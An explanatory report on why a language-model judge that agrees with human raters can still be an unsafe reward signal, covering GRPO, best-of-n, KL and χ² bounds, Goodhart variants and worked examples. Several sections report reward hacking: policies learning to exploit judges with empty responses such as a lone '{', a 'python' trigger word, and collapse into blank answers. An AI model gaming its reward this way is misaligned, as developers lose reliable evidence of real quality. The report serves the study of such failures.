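# Why a language-model judge that agrees with humans can still be an unsafe reward signal

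## What judge–human agreement measures, and what a reward signal is asked to do

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares text in place of a human rater. A developer gives it a prompt, one or more responses and some instructions, and it returns a verdict, such as a mark out of ten, a pass or fail, or a choice between two responses. Sometimes the developer also supplies a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that the judge checks one by one. Developers turned to judges because human rating is slow and expensive, and they now use them for two different jobs.

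One use of a judge is to grade responses that already exist, usually the output of finished models on a benchmark, and that nobody changes in reaction to the marks. In the benchmark *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a small OpenAI model grades some of the answers. Five domain experts relabelled a sample of its decisions without seeing its labels, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark of appeal-court judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at between 0.45 and 0.77, depending on the quality being rated. If a grading judge errs on one response in ten, some marks are wrong and a ranking of models may be slightly off, but the damage stays roughly proportional to the error.

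The other job is training, in which the developer uses the judge's scores to adjust the model that wrote the responses so that it scores higher.

### One step of training

The model being trained, called the policy, defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. In each training step, the developer samples several responses from the policy, and the judge gives each one a score, which serves as the reward. An optimization algorithm then changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The next step samples from the updated policy, and a training run repeats this cycle many times.

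*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm for this. For each prompt, GRPO takes the scores of a group of responses, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much the training step raises or lowers each response's probability. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives an example with eight responses to one prompt, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. The average is 0.675, and the advantages are about +0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last. The six are reinforced equally, even if a human would have ranked them far apart. If all eight had scored 0.8, the policy would have had nothing to learn from. GRPO uses only the differences between responses to the same prompt, so it ignores how generous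 a judge is overall. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is why developers often run it with far more samples per prompt than earlier methods used.

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over responses that the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. An unchanged policy scores 0, and a policy that drops half of its old probability mass and doubles the rest scores log 2, or about 0.69 nats. GRPO usually subtracts a small multiple of the KL divergence from its objective to keep the policy close to its starting point.

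Best-of-n selection needs no training. The developer draws n responses and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If one more response is drawn, each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest, so the kept response beats the new one with probability n/(n + 1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) sets out this result formally. The KL divergence from the model's original distribution is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 8, the win rate is 89% on the judge's scoring and the KL divergence is about 1.2 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the approximation is close when n is small relative to the number of distinct responses the model could give. Researchers like best-of-n because it lets them increase optimization by a known amount. However, its KL divergence is not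 directly comparable with that of reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence to reach the same effect.

### What an agreement figure averages over

Developers normally check a judge before relying on it. They have both humans and the judge rate a fixed set of responses, the validation sample, and compare the ratings. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match or, for numerical scores, a correlation between the two sets. More exactly, it is the probability that judge and human give the same verdict on a response drawn from one particular distribution, so it can change with the distribution even if the judge stays the same. The responses on which judge and humans differ make up the residual disagreement. The dangerous ones for training are the false positives,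 which the judge rates highly and humans reject.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early figure. Six models answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched the human vote 85% of the time, while two humans matched each other 81% of the time. Both figures exclude ties. With ties counted, they drop to 66% and 63% for the first part of each question. The finding did a lot to make language-model judges accepted, though newer models have long since replaced the ones tested.

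Humans disagree among themselves, so any judge will disagree with some of them. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated 150 responses for harmfulness. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard agreement index where 1 is perfect, was 0.807 among the humans and 0.786 for the judge against them. This near-parity is less reassuring than it looks, because human raters' quirks partly cancel when many people vote, while in training a single judge with one set of habits rates everything.

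In a second set of votes that Zheng and colleagues collected from members of the public, GPT-4 agreed with humans 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%, again without ties. They then took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. The test was small, but padding fooled Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 about ten times as often as GPT-4, though their agreement with humans was only three or four points lower.

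The average also hides variation between kinds of comparison. GPT-4 agreed with humans about 70% of the time when the two competing models were close in quality and nearly 100% of the time when one was much better. The responses in a GRPO group all come from the same policy, so they probably look more like the close pairs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt was tuned on 15 code directories until its exact agreement with human labels reached 80%. On the full suite of 54 repositories, the same prompt reached only 51.9%. Some of that drop is ordinary overfitting of the prompt to the subset, but it appeared on a wider sample before any policy had been trained against the judge.

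### From an agreement figure to a reward

Developers nonetheless readily use judges with good agreement figures as reward signals. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict prison terms from the facts of Chinese criminal cases. Along the way, the model lists the factors that bear on the sentence, such as the sum stolen, a confession or the victim's forgiveness. A judge (Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba) scores the list from 1 to 10, and that score makes up 20% of the reward. The other 80% depends on whether the predicted term falls in the same band as the court's actual sentence.

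To test the judge, the researchers had three legal experts rate the factor lists for 200 cases. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.587, while the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.637. Two other candidate judges did worse. Chen and colleagues concluded that the rewards were "reasonably aligned with expert judgments" and trained with GRPO, sampling eight responses per prompt.

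The check is careful by the standards of the field, but its correlation runs across 200 different cases with one list each, while GRPO compares eight lists for the same case. A judge could separate easy cases from muddled ones very well and still rank the eight lists poorly. Chen and colleagues also report only a single agreement figure, with no later check on what the trained model writes. The judge's share of the reward does seem to have helped, as accuracy on a separate test set at training step 140 was 38.4% with it and 36.2% without. That comparison uses real court sentences, so it is good evidence about the predicted terms, but the study leaves open whether experts would rate the factor lists more highly after training.

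*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) tested a judge on 296 human-labelled recordings of an agent operating a phone, found about 90% accuracy, and took this as justification for using the judge to supervise reinforcement learning. The paper limited this claim to the task distribution in its experiments, but a trained agent can behave quite differently on the same tasks. *CogEvol* (2026) came closer to what training needs. Its judge was both the training signal and the benchmark's scorer, and the paper collected human ratings on 128 generated web pages, with two sizes of model each producing eight responses to each of eight prompts. Such a sample can at least show whether the judge correctly ranks different responses to the same prompt.

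### What "safe" means here

In this report, a judge is a safe reward signal if maximizing its scores, with the amount of optimization actually used, does not lower human ratings of the responses. Let H(π) be the average human rating of responses drawn from policy π. If training takes the policy from π₀ to π₁, the reward was safe when H(π₁) is at least H(π₀). Safety in this sense depends on the starting policy, the prompts and the amount of optimization as well as on the judge. This is a weak standard. A run passes if the reward rises while human ratings stay flat, although most people would call that reward hacking. A run also passes if its average human rating holds steady while a small class of responses gets worse.

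Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned the idea into a formal definition of reward hacking, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes up. They start from a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. One of their examples is a traffic simulator that uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated among ordinary drivers, but simulated self-driving cars trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

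A language-model version of the experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one to stand in for human opinion. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training on the proxy without regularization lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a well-chosen KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The same reward was therefore unsafe in one run and safe in the other, and measuring agreement beforehand could not have distinguished the two.

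Agreement does still matter, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove how. Write r for the correlation on the base policy's behaviour, and measure gains in standard deviations. Then the gain in true reward is at least

(1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where χ² is a measure of distance from the base policy that, compared with KL divergence, punishes a shift towards once-rare responses much more heavily. Suppose training raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation. With r = 0.9, the formula rules out a loss as long as χ² stays below about 5.3. With r = 0.6 the limit is about 1.6. Higher agreement buys more room to move, and for any agreement short of perfect the room runs out. Beyond the limit, quality may still hold up, but nothing in the correlation guarantees it.

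### The argument in four premises

The case against reading safety off an agreement figure goes like this:

1. Agreement is an average over the validation sample.
2. Training changes which responses occur.
3. Training moves the policy towards responses that the judge overrates.
4. Human-judged quality can therefore fall while the training reward rises.

Judge–human agreement is, by definition, an average over a sample. A defender of the judge can at most reply that the sample was broad enough to cover whatever training would produce. If it was too narrow, the result is what *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, calls a reward-model generalization gap, the difference between how well a reward predicts preferences on the responses that people labelled and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's responses.

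Training is meant to change the responses, but the change may be small. A policy that has moved half a nat of KL divergence from its starting point still writes mostly what it wrote before, so the agreement figure measured before training should roughly apply. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) similarly treats KL divergence as a budget, with performance liable to level off or decline only past a certain point. How quickly a small error rate grows under selection can be calculated, but how far agreement drifts during a run has to be measured.

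Most of the dispute is over the claim that the policy moves towards what the judge overrates. One objection is that the judge's errors may be random. Gao and colleagues worked through the simplest case, in which the reward equals true quality plus independent noise. Selecting on such a reward still raises true quality, but by less than the reward suggests. If noise and quality vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real. In their experiments, however, true quality rose and then fell, so well-behaved independent noise cannot fully explain the results. There is also reason to doubt that a judge's errors are random, because they tend to repeat. A phrase that earns undeserved credit once will probably earn it again, and each training step reinforces it.

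The other objection is that the policy may be unlikely to produce the responses that the judge wrongly rewards. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy samples, so if the judge's false positives are strings of gibberish that the policy would write once in a billion attempts, they may never matter. But in the sentencing study, the experts' guidelines penalized lists that omitted important factors, while none of the four penalties in the judge's prompt applies to omissions. The model could easily write a short list of the safest factors, and the judge might score it higher than the experts would. Chen and colleagues do not report a shift toward such lists, and the part of the reward tied to real sentences would discourage it.

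Even if all of this is true, it shows only that quality can fall. A policy may pick up a few of the judge's bad habits along with many real improvements and still be better overall. Training also does not always expose the judge's errors. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked every response sampled during training against an answer key and found that its reward never, on average, overstated the policy's accuracy.

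## How optimization turns a small disagreement rate into a large one

Suppose a judge and human raters disagree on 2% of a validation sample drawn from the policy that the developer is about to train. Training can make the disputed responses more common. If it makes no response more than n times as likely as before, then it makes no group of responses more than n times as likely, because a group's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. A disagreement rate of e can therefore grow to at most n × e. For e = 2% and n = 4, the limit is 8%. For n = 64, it is 128%, so the limit doesn't rule out any disagreement rate.

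Best-of-n selection can make any response at most n times as likely as it was before. It can only keep a response that is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance of the response turning up in one draw. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) reaches the same limit by bounding the Rényi divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original one. Rényi divergence is a family of distance measures that includes KL divergence. The measure at the far end of the family equals the logarithm of the largest factor by which any response became more likely, and the paper's bound on it is log n.

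Selection can come close to the limit of n × e. In the worst case, the judge scores the disputed responses above everything else, so it keeps one whenever the draws include one. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which is close to the limit while n × e is small. With e = 2%, best-of-4 gives 7.8% against a limit of 8%, and best-of-16 gives 28% against 32%. High agreement can therefore be enough when n is small. A developer who measures 98% agreement on the policy's own responses, and only ever picks the best of four, can expect the judge and humans to disagree on at most about 8% of the responses kept.

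Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times more likely, but reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves on average, so rare responses can still become much more common. A policy that has moved 0.6 nats from its starting point can have raised a group of responses from 2% to about 31% of its output. That is about a fifteenfold increase, but KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the factor, and log 15 is only about 2.7.

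Training also repeats the selection. Suppose a developer picks the best of eight responses, trains the policy until it reproduces the mix of responses kept, and then repeats the process. The second round picks the best of eight responses that were each already the best of eight, which is equivalent to best-of-64. In the worst case, a group that makes up 2% of responses grows to 15% after one round and 73% after two. A real GRPO step moves the policy much less, but a run has hundreds of steps.

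### A worked example

In a simple example, a policy gives three kinds of responses to one prompt. Half are good, and the judge scores them 1. Another 48% are bad, and the judge scores them 0. The remaining 2% are false positives, which humans reject but the judge scores 1.2, perhaps because it overvalues some feature they share. If any score above 0.5 counts as acceptance, the judge and humans agree on 98% of responses.

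Best-of-n selects a false positive with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 28% at n = 16 and 73% at n = 64. It selects a good response with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.48ⁿ, the chance that the draws contain at least one good response and no false positives. This probability rises from 50% at n = 1 to a peak of 88% at n = 5, then falls. From n = 35 onwards, it is lower than if the response were picked at random. The judge's average score for the selected response keeps rising, from 0.52 with no selection to 1.06 at n = 16 and 1.15 at n = 64.

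Training under a KL penalty follows the same pattern. The policy maximizes its average score minus b times its KL divergence from the starting policy. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(score/b) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At b = 0.25, the multiplier is about 55 for good responses, 122 for false positives and 1 for bad ones. Multiplying the starting shares by these gives 27.3, 2.43 and 0.48, which rescale to 90.4%, 8.0% and 1.6%.

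| Penalty weight b | Good | Bad | False positives | Average judge score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 0.52 | 0 |
| 1 | 71.3% | 25.2% | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 90.4% | 1.6% | 8.0% | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 77.2% | 0.0% | 22.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 31.4% | 0.0% | 68.6% | 1.14 | 2.28 |

At first, the easiest way to raise the score is to replace bad responses with good ones, which gains a full point each time. Once the bad responses are nearly gone, the only way left is to replace good responses with false positives, which gains 0.2 on the judge's scale each time. The turning point comes almost exactly at b = 0.25. Beyond about 1.6 nats, the policy is worse than the developer's starting policy. Experiments with trained models have also produced curves of this shape.

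The judge is the same in every row, but its agreement with humans falls from 98% on the starting policy's responses to 92% on the best policy's and 31% on the last policy's.

Making the false positives rarer helps less than one might expect. If they start at 0.2% of responses, so that agreement is 99.8%, the break-even point moves only from 1.6 nats to 2.8. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model that explains why. One output is good, many others are bad, and the judge overrates the bad ones by a margin γ. The starting policy produces a bad output with a small probability ε, so the judge's mean squared error on its outputs is ε(1 + γ)², which is also small. Yet bad outputs make up at least half of the optimized policy's responses once 1/b reaches (1/γ) × log((1 − ε)/ε). Because this threshold depends on ε only through a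 logarithm, making the errors ten times rarer adds a fixed amount to the optimization needed rather than multiplying it by ten.

### Errors that do less damage at the same agreement rate

This result depends on the judge scoring false positives at 1.2, higher than good responses. If the judge gave both a score of 1, agreement would still be 98%, but optimization would favour both equally over bad responses, and the ratio of false positives to good responses would stay at 2 to 50. However hard the developer optimized, false positives would never exceed about 3.8% of responses, and the good share would approach 96%. If the judge scored false positives at 0.9, their share would grow a little at first and then shrink toward zero under strong optimization. The accept/reject agreement rate is the same in all three cases because it measures how often the judge is wrong, not by how much.

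The agreement rate also ignores the direction of the error. Consider a judge that never accepts a bad response but rejects some good ones. The policy again starts with 50% good responses, but the judge gives a score of 1 to only 48% of all responses and rejects the other 2% that are good. Agreement is 98%, as before. Best-of-16 now keeps a good response more than 99.99% of the time, and after training at b = 0.05 almost all responses are good. The policy loses the kind of good response that the judge wrongly rejects, which matters if some users preferred it, but the average human rating goes up.

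A judge's wrong rejections matter less when the policy has other good answers to the same prompt. If the judge rejects every good answer, training can't reinforce any of them, and it will reinforce a bad answer if the judge accepts one. Wrong rejections can therefore do harm when they cluster, for instance in one language, as *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) found with an exact-match checker.

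Correlation doesn't separate these judges well either. Under the starting policy, the judge that gives false positives a score of 1.2 has a correlation of 0.94 with human verdicts, and the judge that wrongly rejects good responses has a correlation of 0.96. From these numbers, a developer would have little reason to expect that strong optimization ruins the policy trained on the first judge and nearly perfects the policy trained on the second.

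Language-model judges seem to err mostly in the more dangerous direction, accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes them as prone to this error and rule-based checkers as prone to the opposite one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures the two errors separately. On OlympiadBench, a language model checking its own answers flagged only 9–13% of the wrong ones, though nearly every answer it flagged was wrong. Simple tests supplied with programming problems caught 82–91% of failures, and rule checks on logic puzzles caught 35–56%.

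A verifier like the one on OlympiadBench can still have a high agreement rate. If 90% of a policy's answers are correct and the verifier accepts every correct answer, it will agree with the answer key 91% of the time even if it flags only one in ten wrong answers. The same verifier would agree with the key 55% of the time if half of the policy's answers were correct.

False positives may not generally do more harm than false negatives in real training runs, though the arithmetic suggests they do. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems, using two other models as verifiers to provide rewards. The smaller verifier accepted most of the correct programs, but a larger share of what it accepted was wrong. High recall, the share of correct programs accepted, didn't guarantee a useful reward. But each verifier had only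 one training run, and the paper states that its results don't establish that false positives are intrinsically more harmful. The worked example supports a narrower claim, that a false positive is dangerous when the judge scores it above the good responses available to the same policy, and a false negative is dangerous when the policy has no other good response.

### Random noise and systematic error

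So far, each response has had a fixed score, but a judge could also make mistakes at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sets out the standard model of this for a reward of 0 or 1. The judge accepts an incorrect response with probability FP and rejects a correct one with probability FN, regardless of anything else about the response. A correct response then earns 1 − FN on average and an incorrect one earns FP. GRPO subtracts the group average, so only the difference between these two values, 1 − FP − FN, matters.

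With both error rates at 2%, the gap in average reward between correct and incorrect responses shrinks from 1 to 0.96. Training still pushes the policy in the right direction, with a slightly weaker signal. No amount of optimization reverses this, because no kind of incorrect response earns more on average than a correct one. Even if both error rates were 30%, the gap would be 0.4. Training would be slower and need more samples to average out the noise, but the best policy would be the same.

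Language-model judges tend to repeat the same errors. Averaging over more samples does not cancel these errors, and a policy trained on the judge's scores can learn to trigger them reliably.

In a controlled experiment, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that a verifier with a lower error rate before training can produce worse training results. The first verifier accepted numerical answers within a margin on either side of the correct one. The second kept only half of this margin, entirely above or entirely below the correct answer. It made fewer mistakes on the starting policy's answers because it accepted a smaller range of wrong ones. Training with it still went worse, especially for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The likely reason is that errors on one side push every estimate the same way.

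### Regressional, extremal and adversarial Goodhart

These are examples of Goodhart's law, named for the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law, which lead to different predictions about a judge.

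Regressional Goodhart, the mildest form, is the case of independent noise from the previous section, in which quality rises by less than the score. Every imperfect measure has this problem to some degree.

If this were the only problem, a developer whose judge had an agreement rate in the nineties would have little to worry about. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) uses a reward model's accuracy, the share of response pairs it puts in the right order, to calculate what share of the apparent gain is real. It assumes that quality and noise are both normally distributed. Solving its equations gives a real share of 50% at an accuracy of 75%, about 90% at 90%, and over 99% at 98%.

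Independent noise also can't lower average quality below its starting level, whether optimization selects on the score by threshold, by best-of-n or through a KL penalty. For any score threshold, a better response is at least as likely to clear it as a worse one, because their errors have the same distribution and the better response can clear it with a less favorable error. By the definition of safety in the previous section, a judge whose errors are independent of quality is therefore always a safe reward. A judge can be unsafe only if its errors are related to the quality of the response.

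Wen and colleagues tested their prediction with ten reward models, each trained on data with a different share of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the reference, standing in for the human raters, while the others served as rewards for best-of-n selection. Some pairs fell well off the predicted curve. With one reference model, quality hardly dropped as selection became stronger, roughly as expected from independent noise. With another, quality declined under nearly all the rewards, including some with similar accuracy. Since all ten models started from the same base model and were trained on much the same data, their disagreements were probably less varied than those between a judge and people.

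In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the policy into a region where a higher score no longer means higher quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's simple models, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes at a threshold. The worked example has such a threshold at a score of 1. Up to that point, a higher score means a better response, but humans reject every response that scores above it. Very few responses from the starting policy score above 1, so a random sample mostly shows the relationship below the threshold.

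Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a causal form, in which score and quality are correlated only because something else affects both. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better because they contain more information, but padding an answer would raise its score without improving its quality.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own goals that deliberately exploits the measure. In training, this would be a policy that works out what the judge rewards and writes for it. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in 2022 because their models were too weak, and they warned that their results might not extrapolate to models capable of it. Selection alone produces the decline in the worked example, but a policy that searched for the judge's weak spots could find false positives that it would otherwise almost never sample. The 2% starting rate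 would then be a poor guide to how quickly they could spread.

### Low average error and low regret

Several theorems generalize these ideas. The main result of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) is that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy that training on the true reward could have produced. The result holds even when training penalizes moving away from the starting policy.

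This happens because a small average error can include a large error on a rare response. If the average error is ε, the error on a response with probability p can be as large as ε/p. In the worked example, the judge's average error under the starting policy is only 0.024, but it comes from an error of 1.2 on 2% of responses.

A low average error is enough if every possible response has a probability of at least p and the average error is far below p, because then no response can have a large error for optimization to exploit. This condition is realistic for an agent that chooses among ten buttons, but not for a policy that writes paragraphs, because most possible paragraphs have probabilities far smaller than any error rate a developer could measure.

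There is a more practical condition in a theorem by Dandapanthula and colleagues. They assume that training finds the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem, as in the worked example. Regret, with the KL penalty included, is then at most

(1/2b) × C × V,

where V is the variance of the judge's error on the sample that humans labelled. C is a coverage factor. Consider all the policies that training could produce with a reward somewhere between the judge's and the true one. C is the largest factor by which any of them makes a response more likely than it was in the labelled sample. It plays the part of n in the n × e limit.

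In the worked example, V is 0.028. At b = 0.25, C is about 4, and regret is at most 0.23 on a scale where a good response is worth 1. The actual regret is 0.08. At b = 0.05, C is about 34 and the bound rises to 9.7. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee under light optimization but not under heavy optimization, even though the judge's measured error is the same in both cases. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound with a similar structure, in which an amplification factor multiplies the reward model's error on its training data.

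Neither result shows that a typical training run goes wrong. One counterexample is enough to prove that low error doesn't guarantee low regret, and a bound on regret limits the loss without predicting it. Regret is also a stricter standard than safety as defined here. At b = 0.25, training on the true reward would have produced 98% good responses. Training on the judge's reward produced 90%, which is still far better than the starting policy.

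### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty is enough to limit the damage from a flawed reward. The answer depends on whether the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. A normal distribution is light-tailed, but many distributions in finance are heavy-tailed.

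"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction raises the total probability of all responses with reward above some very high t to 1/t. About one response in t then earns more than t, which adds at least 1 to the average.

Suppose rewards follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. If a policy replaces one response in 1,000 with one drawn from those with rewards above 1,000, its average reward rises by about 1.5, while its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.013 nats. Replacing one response in 10,000 with one drawn from those with rewards above 10,000 gives the same gain with a KL divergence under 0.002 nats. If the extreme rewards come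 from errors and true quality is light-tailed, quality barely changes, because a policy this close to the original can't have improved much. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

More encouragingly, they also prove that if quality and error are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar pattern in the simple model where a score equals quality plus error. The effect is only weak for normally distributed errors, but if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a benign regime, a weak one in which further optimization is useless, and a strong one in which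 it does harm. With independent errors, average quality in the strong regime falls back towards the level of the starting policy, but not below it.

The theorem about heavy tails proves that bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. The theorem also has little direct bearing on most judges, because a judge that marks out of ten or gives a pass or fail has a maximum score, and a bounded reward rules out this particular failure. It applies more directly to reward models without such a limit. The researchers tested two open ones, collecting scores for 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model and 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one result on random tokens was ambiguous.

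Random sampling rarely finds extreme values, so they also searched for token sequences that one of the models rated as highly as possible. The best sequence they found was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from that model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. A policy that far from the Llama model could gain much more reward in ordinary ways. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out worse ones. The models tested are also now old.

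Their positive result depends on errors being independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. They also show that it isn't enough for the judge to be right on average at every level of quality. Suppose the judge scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large errors in both directions on middling ones. Its errors average out to zero at each level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses that the judge overrated. The gain in quality then stalls, whereas it would have continued with independent errors.

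They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though open reward models appear to be light-tailed. The worked example fits this explanation. No score exceeds 1.2, so there are no heavy tails, and quality collapses because all the judge's errors are on responses that humans reject.

### Correlation under the starting policy

The inequality from Laidlaw and colleagues in the previous section uses only the correlation r under the starting policy, the gain in the judge's score and the χ² distance. It requires no assumption about tails or independence.

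For the judge in the worked example, r is 0.94. At b = 0.25, χ² is 0.96, and the inequality guarantees that at least 83% of responses are good, while the true figure is 90%. At b = 0.05, χ² is 22.7, and the guarantee drops to 31.2%, close to the true figure of 31.4%. So a policy can lose more than a third of its good responses even when the correlation is 0.94.

Between those two settings, KL divergence rises about fourfold and χ² about 24-fold, because χ² grows with the factor by which a response has become more likely, while KL grows with the logarithm of that factor. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing χ² directly. In their language-model experiment, the best χ² penalty gave a reference score of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the best KL penalty. This difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs, but the χ² runs were more consistent.

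The inequality doesn't guarantee that training on a correlated reward will help. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there is a case where some policy improves both the judge's score and true quality, but the inequality doesn't guarantee a gain for any policy. Also, r doesn't describe the policy that training produces, so developers have to measure again to know how well the judge tracks human opinion later in the run.

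## Which disagreements a trained model picks up

Training multiplies some disputed responses more easily than others, a difference the n × e limit ignores. Some of a judge's errors never appear in the policy's output, and others affect only the question on which the judge made them. The dangerous ones spread to prompts that the judge never scored. To find out which errors spread, researchers have planted known biases in judges, or edited a few verdicts by hand, and then trained a policy on the result.

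### Errors within the policy's reach

Training can only strengthen responses that the policy samples. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first by calculating each known flaw's exposure. They multiplied how often the starting policy writes a response that triggers the flaw by how often the judge wrongly accepts such a response. If a policy replies with only "{" 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of those replies, a training step with 256 responses produces about three undeserved rewards.

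Researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using seven open judges that compare the policy's answer with a reference. The flaws they studied were 14 kinds of empty response that such judges sometimes accept, including a lone "{" and the bare words "Thought process:". In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one of these flaws. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure (undeserved rewards per step) in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. The policy did not learn to exploit any flaw in these runs unless the flaw started with nearly two undeserved rewards per step.

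A judge's overall accuracy reveals little about whether a policy will learn to exploit its errors. Two of the judges had accuracies of 0.979 and 0.933 before training. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in a single run. The more accurate judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, against 13% for the other. Almost no ordinary answers look like this, so the flaw hardly affects measured accuracy.

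The policies exploited judges only on hard problems, which the base model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. This is because GRPO gives an accepted response a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer of the others. If the judge accepts one response out of eight, that response gets an advantage of about 2.6, but if it accepts six, each gets about 0.6. On a hard problem, an empty response is often the only one the judge accepts, so it gets the larger advantage.

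Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only which flaw the model picks up first. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues set up two competing flaws so that the model first picked up the one the judge accepted less often. In three of those runs, the other flaw had replaced it by step 300. Once most responses in a group have the first flaw, only a response with a higher acceptance rate can still earn a positive advantage on average.

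Only 19 of the base model's 174,760 responses were any of the 14 kinds of empty response, and policies that started from these natural rates never exploited a judge within 300 steps. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the policy on data in which they had replaced up to 4% of the answers with each kind. Their results are good evidence about which flaw a policy picks up when several are within reach, but weaker evidence about how often a policy finds one without such fine-tuning.

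A model can learn to exploit a judge's errors unaided. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which five of ten training runs against a pass-or-fail judge collapsed, mostly into writing empty answers. In a controlled arithmetic task from the same survey, training against a checker that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python" cut the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because it earned too little reward compared with a correct answer.

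It is harder to predict when a policy will start exploiting a flaw in the judge than which flaw it will exploit. In *SimHack* (2026), the same starting policy began hacking at very different points in training when the researchers changed the learning rate, the number of samples or the curriculum. Lyu and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed, so their timing estimates may not apply to other recipes.

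### Biases that accompany good work

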